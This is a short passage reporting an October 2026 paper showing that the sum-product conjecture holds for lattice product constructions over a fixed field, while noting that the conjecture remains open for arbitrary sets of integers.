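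In October 2026, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* showed that constructions of the same general kind satisfy the conjecture if the field stays fixed, so a counterexample of this kind cannot use a fixed field. The result applies only to products of lattice sets, and the conjecture remains open for arbitrary sets of integers.
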